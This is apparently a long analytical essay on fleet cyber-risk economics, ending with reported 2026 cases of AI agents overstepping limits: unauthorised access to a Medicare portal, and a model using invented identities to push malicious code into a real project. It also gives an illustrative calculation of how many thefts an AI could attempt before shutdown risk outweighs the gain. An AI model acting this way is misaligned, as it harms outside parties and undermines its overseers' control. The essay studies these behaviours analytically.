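A shared flaw can make a fleet very hard to insure even if the average loss stays the same. Suppose each of 4,000 cars has a 1% chance per year of a hack that costs its owner $50,000. If hackers attack the cars separately, about 40 owners make a claim each year, and rarely more than 60, for an average total of $2 million. If all the cars share one flaw, each year there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 4,000 claims, which would cost $200 million. The average is still $2 million a year, but the hack would bankrupt an insurer that had set aside $3 million.

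Winkelman and colleagues warned that a large attack on self-driving vehicles could cost more than insurers and their reinsurers can pay. Some victims would then get no compensation, and some companies could fail. They suggested that governments consider acting as a reinsurer of last resort, and compared the problem to the one that led to America's Terrorism Risk Insurance Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

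Uninsured losses make an attack more appealing to a saboteur, because the victims take longer to recover, but not to an extortionist, who can't collect money the operator doesn't have.

Companies may also spend too little to prevent such attacks. Nagaraj and Lee show that when a compromise can spread between companies, each one has an incentive to pay only for protection against its own losses. For example, a maker that sells robots to a hundred warehouses bears only part of the cost if all the robots stop. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a regulator should set a minimum level of protection that is higher for companies whose failure would spread further.

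### Limiting how many machines one attack can reach

An operator can make a large fleet less attractive to attackers by ensuring that one break-in reaches only a small part of it. The usual first step is to give each machine its own key, so that a key stolen from one doesn't open the others. Unitree's experience in 2026 shows that separate keys are not enough if a single cloud service will supply any key to anyone who asks.

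The operator can also divide the fleet into groups, each with its own keys and control service. If a 4,000-car fleet had ten groups, each would be worth $800,000 to the profit-seeker in the example, a tenth of the $8 million cost of attacking it. The state is harder to deter because it values the harm to each car at $20,000. A group would have to contain fewer than 150 cars to be worth less than the $3 million cost of the attack, so the operator would need at least 27 groups. Even that might not be enough, because an exploit developed for the first group could make the second much cheaper to attack.

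Splitting a fleet into isolated groups also limits attacks that spread from robot to robot. In the standard network infection model that Nagaraj and Lee use, if each compromised machine infects two others on average, an attacker who starts in a well-connected part of the fleet compromises about 80% of it. If the operator splits the fleet into ten such groups, an attacker with one starting point gets only about 8%. But an attacker who can start in all ten groups gets about 80% again. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that the groups need separate logins and suppliers. Against an attacker who can hit many targets, they write, segmentation without separate credentials is "close to no segmentation at all". If one administrator's password opened all ten control services, an attacker who stole it could start in every group.

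Limits on mass commands reduce the reward without dividing the fleet. Suppose the control service will stop no more than 50 cars an hour unless two employees approve a larger number, and staff notice an intruder within two hours. The intruder could then stop at most 100 cars. Stopping them would be worth $200,000 to the profit-seeker and $2 million to the state, less than either would spend on the attack. If staff took four hours, the intruder could stop 200 cars, which would be worth $4 million to the state and make the attack worthwhile for it again.

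The limit has to be somewhere the intruder can't bypass it, unlike Binance's suspension of withdrawals during the October theft. It could also get in the way during an emergency. If a software fault made the cars dangerous, the operator would want to stop them all immediately, and an attacker might try to trigger that same emergency stop. One solution is to let the cars slow down and park by themselves when they detect a fault, so that fewer situations require a command to the whole fleet.

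Staged updates protect against an attacker who gets malicious software into the update channel. The operator might update 40 of its 4,000 cars on the first day, 400 on the second and the rest on the third. If the new software makes the cars misbehave immediately, only 40 are affected. The attacker can get around this by writing software that behaves normally for a month before doing harm, so the operator also needs to inspect updates and check who made them.

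Releasing updates in stages also slows down genuine repairs. DJI used automatic updates to fix a flaw in its Romo vacuums that exposed cameras, microphones and maps in thousands of homes (Tatar, 2026, *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access*). Unitree's cloud fix was also automatic. A shared update channel lets the maker repair the fleet as quickly as an attacker could compromise it. An operator could release urgent fixes faster than new features, but would then have to guard against attackers disguising their software as an urgent fix. Winkelman and colleagues found that owners who refuse updates could be liable if a hacker used a flaw that an important update would have fixed.

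Running different software on different machines forces an attacker to find more than one flaw to compromise the whole fleet. If half of the 4,000 cars used another control system, an exploit for either system would reach at most 2,000 cars. But the operator would have to maintain and test two systems, and might give each less attention than it would give a single one. Nagaraj and Lee prefer isolated groups to variety alone, because an attacker with a large enough budget can find a way into each version.

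For AI agents, the choice of model can matter more than using a mix of models. At the success rates that Patlan and colleagues measured for prompt injection, an attacker would take over about 750 of 1,000 agents if all used GPT-4o, 380 if half used GPT-4o and half used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ten if all used Claude. The mixed fleet would be safer than the all-Claude fleet only if somebody found an attack that worked on nearly all Claude agents, because the operator would then still have some of the 500 GPT-4o agents.

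## Why known flaws outnumber known attacks

In 2015, a single flaw left about 1.4 million American cars and trucks open to remote attack. The security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used it to take control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving. They got in through the entertainment system and could change the car's speed and operate its brakes, transmission and windscreen wipers. PBS reported that Fiat Chrysler announced a recall the same week. The company knew of no real-world problems other than the researchers' attack.

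In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) describes an attack that worked as long as the car was switched on, required no action from the owner, and left almost no evidence. Yet as of December 2026 there is no well-documented case of a criminal or a state taking over the steering or brakes of a moving car.

*Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), the NIS Cooperation Group's assessment for the European Union, lists many ways researchers have compromised vehicles. They took over driving functions remotely in 2015 and 2016, and in 2022 they found ways in through many carmakers' online services. They have also fooled driving software with stickers on road signs, phantom signs on a digital billboard, and false laser signals aimed from 110 metres away at a car travelling at 60 km/h. The group found no recorded attack on the AI systems inside a vehicle, although the experts it consulted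 thought one plausible.

Researchers keep finding more flaws. Boháč, in *Hackeři mohou převzít kontrolu nad autem, aniž by se ho dotkli*, reports that a Swedish team found more than 400 in recent cars. McRae (2026), in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, says more than a third of connected-car flaws are in apps, websites and cloud services outside the vehicle.

Attackers don't exploit most flaws in ordinary software either. Companies and researchers recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, and the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck that Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. At that rate, attackers would have used only three or four of the 255 flaws in the robot database described earlier. But a low percentage of exploited flaws can still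 mean many victims. Mirai needed only about 60 factory logins to infect 600,000 devices.

### Easier targets pay better

Most computer users neglect security yet come to no harm. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain that an attacker targeting a large population has to make money on average. Knowing a dog's name might give an attacker access to one person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. In *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?* (2013), Herley suggests that economics may explain better than technology why criminals don't hack everyone every day.

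Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calculates how hard it is to pick profitable victims. Suppose that 1 target in 10,000 would yield a profit, and that 1 attack in 20 has to succeed to pay for the failures. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest:

**required ratio = share of attacks that must succeed ÷ share of targets that are profitable = 0.05 ÷ 0.0001 = 500**

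For comparison, Herley cites figures for mammograms, which doctors have had decades to refine. A positive result is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among those without it. A gang that wanted to ransom private cars one at a time would have to know which owners would pay, and it couldn't identify them by their licence plates.

An attacker using the Jeep flaw could have avoided this problem by trying every vulnerable vehicle. Herley calls such attacks scalable, since their cost hardly rises with the number of victims, but warns that they are easy to notice. A gang that locked thousands of Jeeps might have had only a few days before the maker and the mobile network shut it out.

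This explanation fits robotaxi fleets less well. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argues that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs wealth that is visible and concentrated in a few hands. A robotaxi company is easy to identify and loses income from every stopped car, so an extortionist doesn't have to search through many targets to find it.

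Automotive incident counts are consistent with attackers preferring easier targets. VicOne's *Situational Awareness Report* (2026) for the second quarter counts 477 incidents, including 160 ransomware cases, with the largest concentration in office IT. But the counts can't show whether these criminals considered attacking vehicles and decided against it.

### Attackers reuse what works

Even after choosing a target, an attacker may ignore most of its flaws. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, assume that mass attackers avoid building a new exploit while the old ones still earn enough. In their model, an attacker puts off building one if

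**C / (rN) > Δθ × δ / (λ + δ)**

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, N is the number of machines, and r is the yearly revenue from each compromised machine. Δθ is the extra share of machines the exploit could compromise, δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income, and λ is the rate at which owners fix their machines.

Suppose a botnet operator can earn $1 a year from each of a million machines, a new exploit costs $20,000, δ is 10% a year and λ is 90%. The left side is 0.02. If the exploit would reach another 30% of the machines, the right side is 0.03 and the operator should build it now. At 10%, the right side is 0.01 and the operator should wait. A second exploit for the same version of a program reaches no extra machines, so the right side is zero.

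With 5,000 robots instead of a million computers, the left side rises to 4, while the right side can't exceed 0.1. Each robot would have to earn the operator at least $40 a year to justify building the exploit immediately.

Allodi and colleagues tested the model on records from more than a million computers that ran Symantec's security software. They compared pairs of attacks on similar systems over periods of up to three years. About 20% of the pairs that were 1,000 days apart used the same exploits. It took around 800 days before a system was more likely to be attacked through a new flaw than through the old one.

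Attackers also rarely used two flaws in the same version of a program. The main exception was Internet Explorer 7, where the code for one exploit was little more than a rearranged copy of the code for another. The second exploit therefore took almost no work to build, which is when the model predicts that attackers will build one.

These results don't prove that attackers avoid work. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of people who can write exploits could produce the same pattern, although they think the busy underground market in exploits counts against this explanation. Among their simple regressions, the one with the most variables explained only 13% of the variation in the number of computers attacked. The data date from 2013 or earlier and cover ordinary computers.

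Miller's account of the Jeep research supports both explanations. To reach the brakes, he and Valasek had to reprogram a chip between the entertainment system and the rest of the car. If the chip had checked who wrote its new software, Miller doubts they would have continued. He was also disappointed that only one other group, Keen Security Lab in China, had since produced similar work.

Attackers' work aversion should protect robots less as AI makes exploits cheaper. At the average cost of $2.77 per exploit cited earlier, the operator would break even within a year if each of the 5,000 robots earned about a twentieth of a cent.

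### Making money from a moving car

A criminal who could steer somebody else's car would still need a way to profit from it. Herley argues that criminals generally find it much harder to make money from access than to gain it. Because banks can reverse transfers, password thieves need accomplices to turn the stolen money into payments that can't be reversed, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice. A botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

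Remote steering adds little to the profitable crimes described in earlier sections. A car thief can already use a wiring device to drive away. An extortionist can lock the doors and disable the ignition, as in the case Upstream reported, and does not need to move the car.

Gangs that steal freight do find buyers, though. The difficulty of cashing out may explain why nobody attacks brakes for money, but it does little to protect a driverless truck full of food or copper.

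### When people get hurt

Criminals may also avoid attacks that could kill someone, because the police would try harder to catch them. In September 2020, ransomware crippled the university hospital in Düsseldorf, apparently by mistake, since the ransom note named the university rather than the hospital. When police told the attackers that they were endangering patients, they handed over the decryption key without payment and broke off contact. Prosecutors still opened a homicide investigation after a patient who had been diverted to a more distant hospital died, but they later concluded that the attack had not caused her death.

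Attacks that disrupt the public can draw similar attention. In 2021 an attack by the DarkSide gang led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major American fuel pipeline. The gang then said it wanted money, not trouble for society. US investigators recovered about $2.3 million of the $4.4 million ransom, and the government offered up to $10 million for information about the gang's leaders.

Injuring passengers draws extra attention to an attack, and the added risk of punishment can outweigh any likely ransom. Suppose an attack on parked cars carries a 5% chance of a $200,000 penalty, while one that injures passengers carries a 40% chance of a $2 million penalty. The expected penalty rises from $10,000 to $800,000.

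Some criminals accept that risk. Ransomware gangs still attack hospitals, and in 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare disrupted care across the United States and reportedly brought in a $22 million ransom.

### Tracking machines and switching them off

A stolen machine is worth less to a thief if its owner can find or disable it. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. The dealership tracked some of them to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away, and locked them remotely. The thieves couldn't start them, but they looked for someone to bypass the lock and could still have sold the machines for parts.

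The lock reduced what the soldiers could gain from the theft but didn't prevent it, perhaps because they didn't know about the lock. Tracking deterred them even less, because Ukrainian police couldn't go to Chechnya to recover a tractor.

Phones are a better test because thieves had time to learn about the locks. Officials reported that iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York in the year after Apple introduced a remote lock in 2013. Thieves later found other ways to sell stolen phones. In 2025 London's police said they had broken up a gang suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China. Thieves might similarly find buyers who want locked robots only for their parts.

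A remote lock that discourages thieves could also help an extortionist or a saboteur who took over the maker's locking system.

Cameras can be a weak deterrent. Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* describes a thief who took a robotaxi to a San Francisco yoga studio, stole an armful of men's shorts and left in the same car. By the time police served a search warrant in April 2026, Waymo had deleted the video from inside the car. The car's outside cameras blur faces, and police didn't identify a suspect from the account that booked the ride, perhaps because the thief had used stolen login details or a disposable phone.

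Police did catch another thief, who fled a Los Angeles grocery store in a Waymo, by stopping the car. Neither thief hacked anything, and the San Francisco police would probably have moved faster if someone had hijacked a car with a passenger inside. But the San Francisco case shows that recording a crime raises the chance of arrest only if the footage identifies someone and police ask for it before the company deletes it.

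### Attacks unseen or still to come

Some attacks on vehicles may already have happened without anyone noticing. Miller and Valasek attacked the Jeep hundreds of times and repeatedly reprogrammed its control units, but the car never reported a problem to its maker. The NIS Cooperation Group expects attacks on a vehicle's AI to be hard to prove or trace because the systems are complex. Police investigating a single crash may have no reason to suspect a hacker.

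Companies may also keep quiet about attacks they do notice, particularly if they pay a ransom. But some attacks can't stay hidden for long, because an extortionist has to contact the victim and a terrorist usually wants publicity. The attacks most likely to have gone unrecognised are therefore attempts to harm one person, spying, and preparation for later sabotage.

Attackers have also had few robots to target. Chen, Der and colleagues scanned the entire IPv4 address space for systems running the Robot Operating System, a widely used robot software framework, and found an average of just over 190 exposed. Waymo's fleet is only now nearing the size at which, in the earlier example, its control service becomes a better target than a single car.

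Fleet size can't be the whole explanation, since the Jeep flaw affected 1.4 million vehicles. But those vehicles belonged to private owners, so no single operator would have lost income from all of them at once.

Attackers appear to be getting closer to vehicles. VicOne found stronger growth in incidents involving systems close to the vehicle, though its report also covers research, such as a way to install unauthorised software on a 2021 car through its USB port. ThaiCERT's *As Vehicles Become Computers, Researchers Warn Ransomware Is Targeting Not Only Automakers* (2026) reports that about 67% of attacks target cloud infrastructure and telematics, the systems that link cars to their makers' services. An intruder in those systems, even one seeking only customer data, may be able to send commands to cars.

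### Rare attackers who want to cause harm

Criminals tend to repeat profitable attacks, so a long absence of such attacks is informative. It is much less informative about attackers who might appear once in several decades. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody crashes thousands of cars at once. The chance of 11 years without such an attack is 57%. With a yearly chance of 24%, an 11-year gap would still occur one time in 20.

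Nagaraj and Lee argue that, whatever the mix of attackers, the systemic danger from a shared component lies in rare, extreme losses. Suppose profit-seekers cause $20 million of harm a year through many small attacks, and a saboteur has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm. The average loss is $70 million a year, including $50 million from the saboteur. But in nine decades out of ten the saboteur doesn't strike, and an analyst who relied on the record from one of those decades would put the average at $20 million.

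Nagaraj and Lee's claim that this danger grows with the fleet relies on two assumptions: that the attacker's reward rises in proportion to fleet size, and that the cost of the attack stays the same. The first fits a saboteur better than an extortionist, as the earlier ransom example showed. The second is wrong if larger operators have better security.

Another argument is that better detection pushes attackers towards harm that nobody can reverse. This assumes that attackers have a fixed amount of effort and will redirect it when one kind of attack stops working. If they gave up instead, they would do less harm overall.

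The paper's numbers are illustrative, and it describes matching the model to real data as the main unsolved problem. The argument is a good reason not to treat a decade without a catastrophe as proof of safety, but it can't establish how likely one is. If the saboteur's yearly chance of striking were 0.01%, the expected harm would be $500,000 a year, far less than the $20 million from ordinary criminals.

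### Telling "not worth it" from "not yet"

Both readings fit the present record, but they lead to different expectations about what attackers will do as conditions change.

| Development | If attacks are not worth it | If attackers have not got there yet |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi fleets grow fivefold | Gangs keep attacking office computers | Gangs increasingly try to hold control services to ransom |
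| Someone publishes a working exploit for a popular robot | Criminals ignore it | Criminals use it within weeks |
| Driverless trucks carry more freight | Thieves keep tricking human drivers | Thieves start diverting driverless trucks |
| Intruders break into a decoy robot | They use its internet connection or leave | They test its motors or look for the rest of its fleet |

The second development is especially useful because a free exploit removes most of the development cost. If criminals still didn't use it, the reason would more likely be the difficulty of reaching the robots or cashing out, or the fear of arrest. Cheaper exploits would then matter less than the work-averse model implies.

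Researchers have begun to use decoys. Chen and colleagues set up fake robot systems and recorded who scanned them. Botnets scan almost everything, so scanning alone is weak evidence of interest in robots. What intruders do after breaking in is better evidence. Decoys could also protect real machines. Herley suggests creating phantom targets that waste attackers' effort and make profitable victims harder to find.

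Investigators could look for unnoticed attacks by checking a random sample of crashed cars for signs of tampering. If they examined 3,000 and found none, they could be fairly confident that hackers had caused fewer than one crash in 1,000. But this would work only if the cars kept reliable records, and the Jeep kept almost none.

These tests would reveal little about a state that was saving its access for a war. A better sign of such a state would be an intruder who stayed in a fleet's control service for months without stealing data or demanding money, much as Volt Typhoon did in American infrastructure.

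## AI systems as the attackers

All the attackers so far have been people, even when software carried out most of the attack. If a criminal tells an AI agent to break into a company, or a state tampers with a model so that it serves the state, the AI makes the attack cheaper or harder to spot, but the motive still comes from people.

An AI system can also attack without anyone telling it to. It may overstep, which means breaking into something its operators never meant it to touch because that helps with the task they set. For example, a logistics agent that has to get a parcel across town by noon might hijack another company's delivery robot, but it would have no use for the robot after the parcel arrived. An asset-seeking system would take the robot for a goal that nobody gave it, and would still have a use for it after the delivery. AI agents overstepped repeatedly in 2026, but the case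 for expecting them to seek assets is still mostly theoretical.

### Why many goals make assets useful

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. More computing power would help it win, and so would money to buy that power. Unless its designers took special precautions, he expected it to break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He listed resources, self-preservation and better technology among the things that would help with a wide range of final goals. Goals pursued because they help achieve other goals are called instrumental goals.

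In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) hypothesizes that AI systems that meet three conditions will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, because it would help them pursue their objectives. First, they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, business strategy or persuasion. Second, they make and carry out plans, which would exclude an agent that reacts to one web page at a time. Third, they understand reasonably well what they could do with power over people.

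For a payment account or a robot fleet, the argument needs five premises:

1. The system pursues a goal by planning over many steps.
2. Money, computing power or control of machines would help it reach that goal.
3. It recognises this and is able to get them.
4. Nothing else in its goals weighs heavily enough against taking them without permission.
5. Taking them works out better than buying, renting or asking for them.

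If all five premises hold, the system has a motive to attack. But small doubts about each premise compound. If each were 90% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be 59%. At 70% each, it would be 17%.

Today's AI agents already plan over many steps. Money and computing power would help with most goals, but the ability to move physical objects is less obviously useful. A program that proves theorems, for example, has little use for a robot arm, except perhaps to maintain the computers it runs on. Developers try to stop AI systems from taking resources without permission mainly by training them to respect limits and other people's property. Omohundro's prediction that AI systems would seek resources was about systems built without such precautions.

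Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%. These figures are of little use for estimating the risk of theft by AI systems, because Carlsmith's argument requires systems to do more than $1 trillion of damage on the way to disempowering nearly everyone. A system could steal from a few wallets and do far less damage than that.

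### Would a random goal lead to theft?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagines a system with randomly chosen desires and works out which choices it would tend to favour. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its existing desires and give it more options later. He finds no general lean towards acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fears of catastrophe.

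One reply is that money is valuable because it gives its owner more options. Suppose a system can either accept one guaranteed outcome or take money that would buy any one of nine others. If its desires are random, there is a 90% chance that the outcome it most wants is among the nine, so 90% of such systems would take the money.

But a break-in is also risky. Suppose it fails half the time, and failure leaves the system with nothing, an outcome it rates at zero. If its ratings of the other outcomes are spread evenly between zero and one, the share of systems that would attempt the break-in falls from 90% to 45%. Better security would reduce the share further. Among systems with random goals, theft would therefore be common only where it was easy.

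Developers train AI systems to do useful work rather than giving them random goals, and this training could make the systems either less or more likely to seek assets than random goals would. For example, a model that has learned to follow instructions may not seek money at all, while a trading agent has learned to make as much of it as possible.

An AI system also has more reason to acquire resources when its goal spans a longer period. A system whose only goal is to deliver a parcel by noon gains nothing from owning a data centre next year, but an agent that has to keep a business profitable for five years has much more use for savings and spare computing power. Companies want agents that can run such long projects. A short task can still give a system a reason to commit a quick theft, which is how overstepping happens.

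### Buying, renting and asking

Hacking may also be a bad way for an AI system to get what it wants. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 hours on a specialised AI chip, which it could rent for $3 an hour, or $3,000 in total. Each attempt to steal the same capacity costs $100 and succeeds one time in five, so a successful theft takes five attempts on average and costs $500. But if each attempt also carries a 5% chance of shutdown, and the agent values its continued operation at $20,000, five attempts add about $5,000 in expected losses. Theft then costs about $5,500, so the agent should rent.

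An AI agent might not have to pay for more computing power, because a company has good reason to give more to a productive agent. Some people already let agents spend their money, and an agent could simply ask for a larger budget.

The objection that an AI system could rent assets instead of compromising them is strong when the system's operator approves of what it is doing. It is weaker when the system is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, because the operator might refuse to pay and start to investigate. Renting also usually requires an account in the name of a person or company, since an AI system generally can't own property or sign contracts itself. Some assets can't be rented at all on the scale an attacker might want. Waymo, for example, would not rent out control of its whole fleet at any normal price.

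### The AI attacker's calculation

The net-gain formula still applies to an asset-seeking system, but G is now how much the asset raises the system's chances of reaching its goal. A system that wants computing power can use it directly, so it needs no buyer and loses nothing to a resale discount. But banks and exchanges can freeze an AI system's transfers of stolen money as easily as anyone else's.

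AI systems can make the labour for an attack cheap. In the smart-contract experiment described earlier, GPT-5 examined each contract for $1.22. A thousand copies of a model can work at the same time without taking a share of the proceeds, and they don't get tired or testify against one another for a shorter sentence, as human accomplices might. Someone still has to pay for the chips and electricity they use.

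An AI system can't go to prison, but its developer can shut it down or retrain it. That threat is a stronger deterrent for a system with plans for the next ten years than for one that cares only about its current task, which would lose almost nothing if its developer switched it off next week. Short-term goals therefore weaken the deterrent against stealing assets, though they also weaken the motive for collecting them.

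Copies of one model resemble the robot fleets discussed earlier, because the developer can stop them all with one decision. Suppose each attempted theft costs $5, with a 2% chance of bringing in $100,000 and a 0.1% chance of leading the developer to shut down every copy. The system values its copies' future work at $1 million, and after a shutdown it can't use anything it has stolen.

| Attempts | Chance of avoiding shutdown | Net gain |
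|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | $993 |
| 100 | 90.5% | $85,000 |
| 500 | 60.6% | $210,000 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | $98,000 |
| 2,000 | 13.5% | −$334,000 |

Additional attempts raise the attacking system's expected profit up to about 500 attempts, after which each one's expected loss exceeds its expected gain. If the chance of shutdown per attempt doubled to 0.2%, the system would lose an average of $9 on the first attempt, and further attempts would increase the expected loss.

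These illustrative figures assume that the developer can shut down every copy of the system. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, copies run on computers it doesn't control, and switching off one leaves the others running. The calculation also assumes that the system thinks about its future. The threat of shutdown can't deter a system that never considers it, although shutting the system down will still stop it.

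An AI attacker's dependence on hardware limits what it can do with its gains. The leading models need racks of specialised chips, which use a lot of power and sometimes break. The two million devices in the Kimwolf botnet would have given such a system plenty of internet connections but almost no hardware capable of running it. A system that still relied on people for electricity and replacement parts would also have a reason not to damage the economy that provides them.

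### What a robot is worth to an AI

In the opening example, a thief who wanted cash could get only $3,000 for the parts of a $50,000 delivery robot. An AI system might instead keep the robot working and use it to handle physical objects, which software can't do without hardware.

In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) compare robots to limbs and the AI that instructs them to a brain. They are concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. If millions of capable robots are in use when AGI arrives, one software update or hack could put them under the control of a hostile state, or of an AGI with goals its makers didn't intend.

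Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that can move around, handle objects skilfully and run an advanced AI model on their own computers. Few of today's machines come close to this. Most of the world's 5 million industrial robots stay in one place, robotaxis can't handle objects, and robot vacuum cleaners can do little besides clean and observe their surroundings. Humanoid robots have the most suitable bodies, but even they may lack the computing power to run a leading model. Vermeer and colleagues think a robot without that hardware would probably be less useful to an attacker with AGI.

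Fleet size would matter more to an AI system than to a thief. The thief in the earlier example had room for only 30 of the 4,000 delivery robots, but an AI system could use all of them wherever they were if it had enough computing power to direct them.

To an AI attacker, a robot is still worth only as much as the work it does. If the AI system needed a part replaced in a data centre once a week, and a technician charged $100 a visit, a year's work would cost $5,200. Hijacking a robot to save that money would rarely be worth the risk of shutdown. Robots would be worth much more if people refused to do the work, as they might once they knew who was asking and why.

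Vermeer and colleagues' worst case is a coordinated attack on a place like the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which handle about a third of American container shipping. They give no probability for it and acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. In most of their scenarios, people direct the attacks. Their table of threats covers hostile states, organised groups and individuals, but not an AI acting alone. The paper makes a stronger case for what hijacked robots could do than for an AI wanting to hijack them.

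Their main advice, which would also help against human attackers, is to give a robot only the features its job requires. They point out that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They also suggest keeping AGI out of robots' control systems and letting robots install updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station. The charging-station rule would prevent a wireless update from changing a whole fleet at once, but it could also delay urgent fixes.

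Another proposal is a secure wireless channel through which authorised people could steer a robot away from danger. Like a remote lock, it would help owners only as long as nobody else took control of it. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that most restrictions would make capable robots less useful, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands are usually the ones its buyers want.

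### The agent that broke into a Medicare portal

An asset-seeking system, unlike one that merely oversteps, would keep taking assets after finishing its task or sacrifice progress on the task to get them. The incidents that AI developers and testers reported in 2026 provide some evidence on both points.

In June 2026 an OpenAI research team set an agent to look into public spending on medicines. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent tried several ways of getting the information and ended up with unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached both public and non-public files. When the government announced the breach in September, it had no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's personal information.

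In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access to Australian government websites during internal training and evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that four government systems were affected, including the portal. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. A penalty that arrives two or three months late can't do much to deter an agent whose task took far less time.

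The published accounts of the Medicare case describe an agent looking for figures for its research. They don't mention it taking money or computing power, or using its access for anything else. The agent overstepped, but the accounts give little reason to think it had a lasting goal of acquiring assets. But the case was one of many. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

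### The hacking test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, reported a more serious case in August 2026. In a hacking exercise, seven models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately ran them with internet access and without the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

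In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project run by people outside the test. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the model expected a machine in the test network to download the code. The model invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

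A mistake in the instructions contributed by ruling out the intended solution, and Mythos 5 turned to the software project only after permitted methods had failed. But AISI also saw agents overstep in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly, so the mistake can't explain every case.

One agent's behavior looks a little like asset-seeking. It left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents did reuse them. The accounts were a resource that outlasted the agent's run. But they were useful only because other agents had the same task, and AISI concluded that the agents were acting to complete that task.

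In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view. They think the model's reasoning was biased towards completing its assigned task, and probably not towards some other aim, though they say this is difficult to analyse. They restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code, using a simulated internet so that nobody could be harmed, and edited the summary of its earlier work to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.

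Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although it usually said when asked directly that attacking would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced attacks to 3 of 25 samples (12%), so an explicit ban worked much better than information about the victim.

Anthropic's own replays suggest that Mythos 5 was easier to deter before the attack than during it. Starting from early points in the run, the model began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% when Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% if edits showed that it was dealing with real developers. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic suspects a kind of "momentum". The net-gain formula includes harm to the victim only if the attacker cares about it or expects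 punishment for it. That harm seems to have had some effect on Mythos 5's behavior before the attack began and very little afterwards.

### When models hold back

To check whether the behaviour happened by chance, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave for not going through with an attack when it held back.

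| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
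| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Models' reasons for not attacking may be more informative than their attack rates. A model that holds back because an attack is too difficult, much as a human criminal would, may attack more often as it becomes more capable. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, so its clean record is less reassuring than that of Opus 5.5.

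Some of the rates are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models often suspected they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they reliably act as their developers intend. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 is genuine. The study also covers only hacking exercises, where the task is to break into systems, so an agent that books deliveries might overstep much less often.

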